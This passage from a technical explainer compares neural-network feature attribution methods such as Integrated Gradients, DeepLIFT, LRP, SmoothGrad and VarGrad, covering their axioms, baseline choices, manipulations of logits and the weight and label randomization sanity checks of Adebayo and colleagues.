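The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. Moving the feature from the baseline $x = 0$ to the input $x = 2$ raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0 because the function has saturated and is flat there.

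| Method | Score at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution | 0 |
| LRP ($\epsilon$-rule) | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise $\sigma = 1$ | 0.16 |
| VarGrad, noise $\sigma = 1$ | 0.13 |
| SmoothGrad and VarGrad, noise $\sigma = 0.15$ | practically 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 |

Integrated Gradients averages the slope between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of that interval and 0 over the second, so the average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1. DeepLIFT compares the ReLU's output at the input with its output at the baseline and also gets 1. Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP avoids flat regions in the same way, but the $\epsilon$-rule uses only the ReLU's state at the input, where the ReLU is off, so the score is 0.

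SmoothGrad and VarGrad give nonzero scores only if some noisy copies of the input reach the bend at 1. With $\sigma = 1$, the bend is one standard deviation away, as it was for the inactive ReLU in the earlier example, so the scores are again 0.16 and 0.13. With $\sigma = 0.15$, the bend is almost seven standard deviations away, and fewer than one copy in 70 billion would reach it. The usual advice is to set $\sigma$ to 10 to 20 percent of the feature's range, which is 0.2 to 0.4 for a feature that runs from 0 to 2. Even at 0.4, with 50 copies, there is a 73 percent chance that they all land on the flat part and both methods return exactly zero. Integrated Gradients gives 1 at any input beyond the bend.

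The gradient of 0 still correctly shows what a small change to $x$ would do, but not how much $x$ contributed.

### Which methods satisfy the axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an unnatural test image, so they turned to axioms, properties that every attribution method should have. Five of their axioms matter here, and three are familiar from the linear model: completeness (the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$), the dummy property (an unused feature gets zero) and linearity (the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores). Sensitivity requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and give different outputs. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, even if they compute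 that output differently.

| Method | Sensitivity | Dummy property | Completeness | Linearity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| SmoothGrad | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | only in theory | yes | no | no | yes |
| VarGrad | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Gradient times input | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
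| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution | no | no | no | no | no |

Integrated Gradients is complete because adding up a function's slope along a line gives the total change in the function. Completeness implies sensitivity because, if only one feature differs from the baseline, every other feature scores zero and the one that differs must receive the whole change. The gradient fails sensitivity in the example above, although Sarpong and Commey list it as passing.

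SmoothGrad can also fail sensitivity because positive and negative slopes cancel. For $f(x) = |x|$ at $x = 0$, half the noisy copies have slope 1 and half have slope −1, so the average is 0. SmoothGrad-Squared doesn't have this problem. Its expected score is positive whenever a feature changes the output anywhere, because Gaussian noise can reach any part of the function. The score computed from 50 copies can still be zero, as the saturated example shows. VarGrad fails sensitivity even in theory because it gives every feature of a linear model a score of zero.

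VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared are not linear because they square the gradients. Doubling a model's output quadruples its scores. Both methods also give $f$ and $-f$ the same nonnegative scores, even though the two models' outputs always sum to 0.

The first five methods in the table use only the function's derivatives (and, for gradient times input, the input itself), so they don't depend on how the network implements the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) likewise lists SmoothGrad as implementation invariant. Guided backpropagation does depend on the implementation. For example, the saturating function can also be written as $x - \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$. At $x = 2$, guided backpropagation gives 0 for the original version and 1 for this one, because it passes the positive signal along the direct connection from $x$ but blocks the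 negative signal that would cancel it.

DeepLIFT needs two features to show the same defect, since with only one feature completeness fixes the score. Sundararajan and colleagues use these two networks:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The inner expressions differ only when $x_1 < 1$, and then both outputs are 0, so the networks always give the same output. At the input $(3, 1)$ with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both. DeepLIFT gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for $f$ but $(2, -1)$ for $g$, because it multiplies two-point slopes layer by layer. The chain rule justifies this for derivatives, but it does not hold for such slopes in general.

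The same pair shows why DeepLIFT fails the dummy property. A network that computes $f - g$ always outputs 0, so neither feature affects the output, yet DeepLIFT gives them −0.5 and 0.5. Guided backpropagation gives them 1 and 0.

LRP's attributions depend on how its rule treats biases. The form that equals gradient times input in a ReLU network gives $(3, -1)$ for both $f$ and $g$. A form that divides the bias's share among the inputs gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for $f$ and $(2, -1)$ for $g$, consistent with Sundararajan and colleagues' finding that LRP gives different attributions for the two networks.

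Implementation invariance matters in practice because a network often has more weights than its function needs, so two training runs can produce the same function with different weights. If the two networks' attributions differ, the difference reflects something like the random starting weights instead of the model's behaviour.

These axioms narrow the choice of method but don't leave only one. Integrated Gradients is one of the path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a cost-sharing theorem by the economist Eric Friedman for the claim that only path methods satisfy the dummy property, completeness, linearity and implementation invariance together. They also prove that the straight line, which Integrated Gradients uses, is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally, though averages over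 several paths can do so too. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, which is the smaller value along the whole line, while a Shapley-style average gives each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

### What completeness costs

Completeness requires a baseline because the scores must add up to the change in the model's output from its value at the baseline. Different baselines can give different attributions. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, Sarpong and Commey show that Integrated Gradients gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ with the baseline $(1, 0)$. Both results are correct for their baselines, and the second gives $x_1$ no credit because only $x_2$ changes between $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$.

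Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is near zero, so that the scores can be read as explaining the output itself. They say the baseline should also contain no signal. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" was zero, but with that image as the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet the two requirements, and they preferred black because it can give cleaner edges. For text, they used a vector of zeros. It corresponds to no actual word, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words vectors close to zero.

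The other drawback, which gradient times input shares, is that a feature equal to its baseline value gets a score of zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores zero. A different path from the baseline to the input helps only if it takes the pixel away from black and back again.

### Gaussian noise instead of black

Several groups have tried to fix these problems with generative models, which are networks trained to produce realistic images. Their methods start from random noise instead of a black image and follow the curved path along which the generator turns the noise into the photograph. This changes both the baseline and the path, so an improvement could come from either.

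In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) separated the two. They proved that one theoretical ideal for such paths, which moves noise to images at the lowest total squared distance, consists of straight lines anyway. With the endpoints fixed, bending a path can change how the sum of the scores is divided among the pixels, but not the sum itself.

Their experiments used three image datasets (ImageNet, Oxford-IIIT Pet and Oxford Flowers-102) and two classifiers, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. For each of two generators, they compared the full curved path with straight lines from three starting points: the same noise, a different photograph's noise, and fresh Gaussian noise, which needed no generator. They clipped the Gaussian noise to the range of pixel values.

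The table below shows four of the nine measures used to judge the results, averaged over the six combinations of dataset and classifier. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the probability of the correct class, so lower is better. Insertion adds those pixels first, so higher is better. Faithfulness correlation correlates the summed scores of random groups of pixels with the fall in output when those pixels are removed. The last column shows how similar the map stays when the method explains a different class, so lower is better.

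| Baseline and path | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness correlation | Similarity across classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, straight line | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.612 |
| Generated path (PixelDiT) | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.585 |
| Generated path (diffusion model) | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 0.613 |
| One Gaussian draw, straight line | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.527 |
| Average of 16 Gaussian draws, straight lines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.400 |

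Curved paths brought no consistent benefit. Straightening the diffusion model's path improved the result in 33 of 48 statistical comparisons and worsened it in 3. For PixelDiT, straightening improved the result in 10 comparisons and worsened it in 13. Using another photograph's noise did better than using the photograph's own in 33 of 96 comparisons and worse in 7. The single Gaussian draw did better than the full generated path in 40 of 48 comparisons for the diffusion model and worse in none. For PixelDiT, it did better in 23 of 48 and worse in 5.

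The single draw is the fair comparison with a generated path because both use 100 gradient steps, while the 16-draw version uses 16 times as many. Averaging over baselines still made better use of the extra computation than averaging over paths, beating 16 randomized paths from one Gaussian baseline in 40 of 48 comparisons. Kavak and Wachinger rank averaging over baselines first on seven of the nine measures, though the ranking leaves out methods they could run on only one of the classifiers. One of these, Guided Grad-CAM, placed its top-scoring pixels on the object more often.

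The tests may account for part of the black baseline's poor results. They replace removed pixels with the average colour of the training images, which for ordinary photographs is close to mid-grey, the centre of the Gaussian noise. Scores computed against a black baseline describe the effect of turning pixels black, which the tests don't measure. The noise does solve the problem of black pixels, however. After clipping, about 16 percent of the noise values are exactly black, so over 16 draws a black pixel will almost always differ from most of its baselines.

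### Adding a constant to the data

Implementation invariance covers networks that compute the same function of the same input. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested a slightly different case, in which someone changes how the data are coded and adjusts the network to match. They add a fixed vector $m$ to every input. A first-layer unit that computed $w \cdot x + b$ now receives $x + m$, so they change its bias to $b - w \cdot m$:

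$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b$$

Everything after the first layer is unchanged, and so are the predictions and the gradient. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attribution should not change either, and call this requirement input invariance.

The problem appears in the linear model from the previous section, where shifting the features changes the scores but not the output. At $(1, 4, 2, 0)$, gradient times input gave $(3, -8, 0, 0)$. Subtracting 1 from every feature turns the input into $(0, 3, 1, -1)$, and a new bias of 1.5 keeps the output at −5. Gradient times input is now $(0, -6, 0, -0.5)$. Integrated Gradients produced the same scores for the original model with a baseline of all ones, because 0 in the new coding means the same as 1 in the old.

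For their experiment, Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then shifted the values to run from −1 to 0. The results followed the algebra:

| Method | After a uniform shift | After adding a checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | unchanged | unchanged |
| PatternAttribution | unchanged | unchanged |
| Gradient times input | changed | changed |
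| LRP | changed | changed |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | changed | changed |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | unchanged | changed |

The checkerboard experiment covered the attribution methods from PatternAttribution down, and the first row's checkerboard entry follows from the algebra. The black baseline survives a uniform shift because Kindermans and colleagues define black as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which shifts with the data. It fails with the checkerboard because a uniform image can't match a shift that differs from pixel to pixel. The checkerboard then shows up in the attribution map, although the predictions don't depend on it. Kindermans and colleagues also used a drawing of a cat to construct a shift that would make gradient times input produce a chosen attribution.

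SmoothGrad inherits the behaviour of whichever method it averages. They did not test VarGrad, but the shift leaves the gradient on each noisy copy unchanged, so the variance is unchanged too. For gradient times input, the shift leaves VarGrad unchanged only in a linear model. In a nonlinear network, the gradient varies between copies, so multiplying it by the shifted input changes the variance.

The test is stronger evidence against hidden baselines than against Integrated Gradients. If the user shifts the baseline along with the data, from $x'$ to $x' + m$, every point on the line between the baseline and the input also moves by $m$, so the scores stay the same for any shift, including checkerboards. Gradient times input and LRP don't allow this adjustment because their baseline is fixed at zero. Passing the test is also weak evidence in a method's favor, since any method that uses the input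 only to decide which units are active passes automatically.

### Adding a function to every logit

A classifier's logits can change while its probabilities stay the same. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same amount to all of them has no effect. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this amount can be any function $g(x)$ of the input:

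$$\tilde f_c(x) = f_c(x) + g(x), \qquad \nabla \tilde f_c(x) = \nabla f_c(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

Suppose a classifier has two classes with logits $f_1 = 3x_1$ and $f_2 = x_2$. The gradient of $f_1$ is $(3, 0, 0)$. Adding $100x_3$ to both logits changes this gradient to $(3, 0, 100)$, so the third feature dominates the attribution even though it has no influence on the probabilities.

This doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the two logits are different functions. The user has to choose which function to explain. Sundararajan and colleagues define the model's output as a number between 0 and 1, such as a probability, but most attribution software works on logits.

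VarGrad is unaffected when $g$ is linear, because each derivative changes by the same constant on every noisy copy, and adding a constant does not change a variance. This insensitivity to constants also makes VarGrad useless on linear models. By contrast, SmoothGrad rises by 100 for $x_3$, and SmoothGrad-Squared rises from 0 to 10,000. VarGrad does change when $g$ is nonlinear. For example, if $g = x_3^2$, its derivative is $2x_3$, and VarGrad for $x_3$ rises from 0 to $4\sigma^2$.

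Such changes are easy to make in a real network. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered VGG19, an image classifier, without changing its probabilities. Heatmaps computed from the logits then highlighted the upper left corner of the image, whatever the class, while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two ordinary training runs could also produce models with the same probabilities but very different logit gradients.

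An obvious remedy is to explain the logarithm of the probability, whose gradient is

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla f_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

Adding $g$ to every logit adds $\nabla g$ to the first term, and the second term subtracts it again because the probabilities sum to 1. In the two-class example, the gradient is $(1 - p_1) \times (3, -1, 0)$ with or without the added term. This gradient also gives a negative score to $x_2$, which is evidence for the other class that the gradient of $f_1$ did not capture.

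With log-probabilities, even VarGrad works on this linear classifier. The factor $1 - p_1$ varies between noisy copies, so the VarGrad scores are proportional to $(9, 1, 0)$. These scores rank the two used features correctly and give the unused one zero.

The factor $1 - p_1$ also has a drawback. When the classifier is 99.9 percent sure, this factor is 0.001 and makes the whole gradient a thousand times smaller. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that small random effects of training can then dominate the gradient. Explaining the difference between two logits, $f_1 - f_2$, cancels $g$ without this shrinkage, but it covers only one rival class, and in a linear classifier VarGrad is zero again.

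Using log-probabilities doesn't prevent every manipulation. Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny, fast wave to the loss (the negative log-probability). Adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\, x_1)$ changes the loss by at most 0.001, but changes the slope for $x_1$ by up to 10. SmoothGrad averages the wave away if the noise is much wider than the wave, but with the same noise, the wave adds about 50 to VarGrad's score for $x_1$. It changes Integrated Gradients scores by at most 0.002, but a wave in two features can change them much more. Suppose the wave is $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,(x_1 - x_2))$, the input is $(1, 1)$ and the baseline is all zeros. Then $x_1 - x_2$ is 0 along the whole line from baseline to input, where the wave is steepest, so the scores change by 10 and −10.

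Some evidence also favours logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based methods and methods like Integrated Gradients located planted features better when they explained logits than probabilities. Methods like Grad-CAM tended to do better with probabilities. For the plain gradient, the comparison between logits and probabilities also applies to log-probabilities, because the gradient of a probability is $p_c$ times the gradient of its logarithm, so both rank the features of a given input identically.

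Although logit gradients can be arbitrary, they often highlight sensible parts of a photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits can be read as a rough model of how likely each image is within its class. The gradients would then show how to make an image more typical of that class, rather than explain the classifier's decision. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with extra terms that made this implicit model better or worse. They then removed the pixels with the lowest gradient scores and measured accuracy. It held up best when the gradients came from the networks with the better implicit model, and worst when they came from the network with the worse one.

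In a second experiment, gradients from the improved networks identified the pixels that were unimportant to an ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. This is hard to explain if a gradient map mainly shows how a particular network decides. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers. They also recommend that pixel-removal tests track probabilities or accuracy, because tests that track logits have the same weakness as logit-gradient maps.

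### What the axioms leave open

Integrated Gradients satisfies all five axioms in the table, but this guarantees less than it may seem to. Completeness, linearity and the dummy property tie the scores to gradient times input, exactly for a linear model and, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau show, up to a remainder for any smooth one:

$$E(x) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder}$$

For inputs between 0 and 1, they show that the size of the remainder is at most $L_x d M / 2$, where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the largest curvature of the model and $L_x$ limits how much the attribution can change when the model's output changes slightly. They conclude that the axioms are too restrictive and suggest that known problems with gradient times input, such as its resemblance to an edge detector, may carry over to every method that satisfies the axioms.

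The bound is too loose to establish this for deep networks. In the saturating example, gradient times input is 0 and Integrated Gradients is 1, so the remainder is the entire score. Integrated Gradients also doesn't meet the condition behind $L_x$. In the example of the wave in two features, a change of 0.001 in the output moved the scores by 10, and a faster wave would move them further. Integrated Gradients does satisfy a separate bound, which says that the average gradient along the line can differ from the gradient at the input by at most $M$ times half the line's length. Under either bound, the methods have to agree only when the model is close to linear.

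A more damaging result comes from Bilodeau and colleagues, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They prove that complete and linear methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour. The idea is visible with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Compare three functions:

- $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which is flat at 2
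- $x/2$, which is rising at 2
- a function that equals $x$ up to 1.5 and $3 - x$ after that, which is falling at 2

All three go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method gives $x$ a score of 1 in each case. The user can't tell from this score whether raising $x$ would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The same problem arises in models with many features when the output is a sum of one-feature functions. By linearity, each feature then gets the score it would get alone, which depends only on its function's values at the baseline and the input.

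The theorem states this for a test that uses the attributions to answer a yes-or-no question, such as "does the output rise with this feature near this input?" The test's rates of correct yes answers and correct no answers, each taken in the worst case over the possible models, sum to at most 1. Answering at random, without using the attributions, achieves a sum of exactly 1.

The result requires a set of possible models that includes functions that behave differently near the input and compensate elsewhere, as neural networks can. To leave room for that compensation, the baseline can't lie entirely within the neighbourhood in question. The result also covers only methods that are complete and linear, which excludes the plain gradient, a method that does distinguish the three functions.

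Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is a different claim, and the theorem doesn't make it: Integrated Gradients satisfies the axioms and still can't answer the question. (A separate result, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), does have that form, but it concerns rankings of correlated features when several equally good models are available.)

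A defender of completeness can reply that the score of 1 is correct, because it measures the feature's contribution relative to the baseline, which is 1 in all three functions. On this view, the mistake is to read a contribution as a prediction about small changes. This is a fair defence of the method but not of many of its uses, since people often want to know what they could change to get a different result. For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In the example, evaluating each function at 1.9 and 2.1 is enough.

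Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that completeness is not the underlying problem. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions at other inputs more than the prediction alone does. By this standard, even the plain gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a function can have a given slope at one point and take almost any value a short distance away. Their results are for tabular data and hold for any finite number of explanations.

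The gradient becomes informative once the user knows limits on the model's slope and curvature. Suppose a classifier outputs yes when its score is positive, the score at some input is 0.5, and the slope never exceeds 2. Given only these facts, the output could change at a distance of 0.25. If the user also learns that the gradient at the input is zero and the curvature never exceeds 1, the output can't change within a distance of 1. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest giving people information about the model's stability along with the attribution.

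## Randomizing a network's weights and training labels

The axioms apply to any function, trained or not, so they don't show whether the saliency maps of a real image classifier depend on what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing trained weights with random numbers, or training a network on shuffled labels, and checking whether the attributions changed. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, and guided backpropagation failed. The results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were mixed, because their maps looked much the same but the signs of their scores changed.

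### How the tests work

The weight randomization test has two forms. In cascading randomization, the experimenter replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, then also randomizes the layer below, and so on down to the first layer, computing new attributions for the same images after each step. After the first step, the network's predictions are already random guesses because the output layer combines features at random, but the lower layers still detect the same edges, textures and object parts until they are randomized too. In independent randomization, the experimenter randomizes one layer at a time and leaves all the others as trained, which shows how much the attribution depends on that layer alone.

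The main network in the experiment was Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs. Its top five predictions included the correct class for 93.9 percent of test images. Its layers come in blocks of parallel filters, so Adebayo and colleagues randomized it block by block, in 17 steps. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one with three fully connected layers, and trained each on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). On MNIST, the convolutional network classified 99.2 percent of test images correctly, and the fully connected one 98.7 percent. The new weights came from a normal distribution with its extremes cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

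The label randomization test used only the small networks. It shuffles the training labels, so a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7. This leaves no rule to learn, so the network has to memorize each picture's label. Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks until they reproduced more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels, though the networks did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared each network's attributions with those of a network of the same design trained on the true labels, using the same test images for both.

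How a good attribution should behave is less obvious in the label test than in the weight test. A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that the features that help a network classify a picture might also help it memorize the picture, so even a perfect attribution could look similar for networks trained on true and random labels. A large change is also hard to interpret on its own, because two networks that learn the same true labels from different random starting weights can have different attributions. Showing that the labels caused a change would require comparing it with the change between two such networks.

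### Measuring how similar two maps are

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity, and some of their results depend on which one is used.

Two of the measures are versions of Spearman's rank correlation. It ranks the pixels of each map by score and compares the ranks. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$, and no scores are tied, the correlation over $n$ pixels is

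$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the pixels have the same ranking in both maps, about 0 if the rankings are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The first version ranks pixels by absolute value, and the second keeps the signs. For example, the four-pixel maps $(4, -3, 2, -1)$ and $(4, 3, -2, -1)$ have a correlation of 1 with absolute values but only 0.2 with signs.

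The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps one small window at a time and averages the results. For windows $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, variances $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(a, b) = \frac{(2\mu_a \mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The first factor compares average brightness, and the second compares the pattern within the window. The windows in this experiment were 5 pixels wide.

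The last measure correlates the two maps' histograms of gradients, where "gradient" means the change in brightness across the map, not the derivative of the network. Each histogram records the directions in which brightness changes within a cell of 16 by 16 pixels. The usual version treats opposite directions as the same, so a map and its negative have identical histograms.

To check what a high value means, Adebayo and colleagues compared the attributions for 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four measures were within 0.005 of zero for the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, so none of the measures is high by default. The comparison didn't test how similar two maps would be if they shared only the photograph, which is more useful to know for methods that multiply by the input.

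### Results for each method

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes | pass |
| Grad-CAM | map changes, but SSIM stays high | map changes and becomes disconnected | pass |
| Guided backpropagation | hardly changes until the lower layers are random | changes, but still marks most of the digit | fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | hardly changes | no comment in the text | fail |
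| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | shapes remain, signs change | shapes remain, signs change | mixed |
| SmoothGrad | no comment in the text | map changes | no verdict |
| VarGrad | maps without comment | no comment in the text | no verdict |

Independent randomization, which randomizes one layer at a time, gave similar results. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same whichever layer was randomized, and the object's shape remained visible in the gradient times input and Integrated Gradients maps.

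Adebayo and colleagues first wrote that guided backpropagation's maps did not change at all under cascading randomization, but later corrected this. The maps don't depend on the higher layers' weights, but they become distorted once the lower layers are random too. Even the map from a completely random network closely resembles the input image. The method fails because it discards negative signals at every ReLU, which removes most of what the higher layers' weights contribute.

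Adebayo and colleagues took a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray and computed guided backpropagation maps before and after randomizing all its weights. The two maps were practically indistinguishable. A doctor who found the first map convincing would have had the same reason to trust the second, even though it came from a network that had learned nothing about bones.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) applied cascading randomization to VGG-16 and found that deconvolution, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and one form of LRP also gave maps that did not depend on the higher layers. The outcome depends on the network as well as the method, and the network mattered more when Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran both tests on networks that locate objects in photographs, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*.

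The result for Guided Grad-CAM is less certain. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so it has to be zero wherever the Grad-CAM map is zero. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' submitted manuscript noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical to the guided backpropagation maps, pixel for pixel, even in a corner where Grad-CAM was zero, which suggests a mistake in the code. The published paper defines the product correctly and reports the same result. But if Grad-CAM's zero regions move when the weights change, a correctly computed product has to change too.

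Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. Its maps changed visibly, but on Inception v3 their SSIM scores stayed among the highest, along with those of guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid and sets negative regions to zero, so most windows of 5 pixels are nearly flat. When two compared windows are both all zeros, only the constants in the SSIM formula remain, and the SSIM is 1. The high scores may therefore reflect the empty parts of the maps more than any similarity over the object.

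### Why shapes remain when signs change

The first step of cascading randomization can be analysed exactly. Each logit is a weighted sum of the outputs $h_j$ of the last hidden layer, plus a bias, so its gradient is a weighted sum of their gradients:

$$\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j v_{cj} \, \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Replacing the output weights $v_{cj}$ with random ones makes the map a random weighted sum of the same hidden-unit gradients. Flipping the sign of every weight flips the sign of every value in the map, and both sets of weights are equally likely. The expected signed rank correlation with the original map is therefore exactly zero.

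This holds for the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, because their scores are all weighted sums of this kind. Consistent with this, Adebayo and colleagues found on Inception v3 that the signed correlations of the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients coincided, and fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

A signed correlation of zero is weak evidence that a method is informative. A method that returned the photograph multiplied by the network's output would always show the same photograph, either as a positive or as a negative. Its signed correlation would still average zero, because the output of a network with a random top layer is as likely to be negative as positive.

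The sizes of the scores don't cancel in this way. If many hidden units are sensitive to a bird's outline, most random mixtures of them will be sensitive to it too. The absolute-value map can then keep some of its shape as long as the lower layers keep their trained weights.

Multiplying the gradient by the input preserves even more of the shape. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied ImageNet photographs, pixel by pixel, by pairs of random vectors $u$ and $v$ that stood in for the gradients of two unrelated networks. The products $x \odot u$ and $x \odot v$ remained similar no matter how much the vectors differed. The researchers concluded that methods close to gradient times input might mostly return the input when the gradient looks like noise.

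A short calculation shows how strong this effect is. The logarithm of $|x_i u_i|$ is $\log|x_i| + \log|u_i|$. The first term is the same in both products and the second is independent, so the correlation between the logarithms of the two maps is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\log |x_i|)}{\text{Var}(\log |x_i|) + \text{Var}(\log |u_i|)}$$

If the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the random numbers are Gaussian, the two variances are 1 and about 1.23, which gives a correlation of 0.45. Two unrelated gradients can therefore produce maps that agree substantially in absolute value. Multiplying all the random numbers by a constant leaves this correlation unchanged. If the scores keep their signs, the correlation averages zero, because each pixel's score is equally likely to be positive or negative.

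The effect is strongest when much of the image is exactly zero, as in MNIST, where the background is black. Every zero pixel scores zero whatever the network does, so the digit stands out against an empty background. One reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper saw this special treatment of zero as the main reason to avoid methods that multiply by the input, and the result of the randomization test as a side effect. In a drawing of a digit, zero means no ink, but in a photograph there is no good reason to treat black differently from grey or white.

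### What the experiment shows about VarGrad

SmoothGrad appears in the main figures for the weight test, but Adebayo and colleagues discuss it in the text only for the label test, where its maps changed substantially, as the gradient's did. VarGrad appears only in the appendix, where they define it and show its maps for the small MNIST networks under both cascading and independent randomization. They give no correlation for VarGrad and don't say whether it passes, so the experiment isn't evidence either way.

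The analysis of the output layer does allow a prediction. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the new output weights. Averaged over many random draws, the VarGrad score of pixel $i$ is

$$s^2 \sum_j \text{Var}\left(\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

where the variance is over noisy copies of the image. (For SmoothGrad-Squared, the mean square replaces the variance.) Reversing the signs of the weights doesn't change these scores, so nothing cancels. On average, the map marks the pixels where the slopes of the hidden units vary most. The trained network's VarGrad map is built from the same slopes, so the two maps are likely to share some of their shape until the lower layers are random as well. How much they share depends on the network.

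VarGrad maps also have no negative values, so changes in sign can't reveal a difference between them. For Integrated Gradients, the signed rank correlation separated the trained network from the random one even when the absolute-value maps looked alike. For VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and Grad-CAM, the signed and absolute-value rank correlations are identical, so these methods can pass only if the map becomes bright in different places.

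Taking the variance of gradient times input solved the problem with linear models, but it brings back the image. If the noise on a pixel has little effect on that pixel's own slope, the score is approximately

$$x_i^2 \, E^{\text{Var}}_i + \sigma^2 E^{\text{SG}^2}_i$$

where both $E$ terms use the plain gradient. In a linear model the first term is zero and the input has no effect. In a network whose slopes vary, the first term multiplies each score by the squared pixel value, so bright parts of the photograph can stay visible after randomization.

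### Why untrained filters trace edges

Some saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector. To see how this can happen without any training, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer. It slides a single 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grey-scale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i,j} \text{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

Here $(w * x)_{ij}$ is the weighted sum of the pixels around position $(i, j)$. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the unit at that position is active and 0 if it is not. Each pixel away from the border affects nine units, so the chain rule gives

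$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p,\, q \,\in\, \{-1, 0, 1\}} w_{pq} \, a_{i+p,\, j+q}$$

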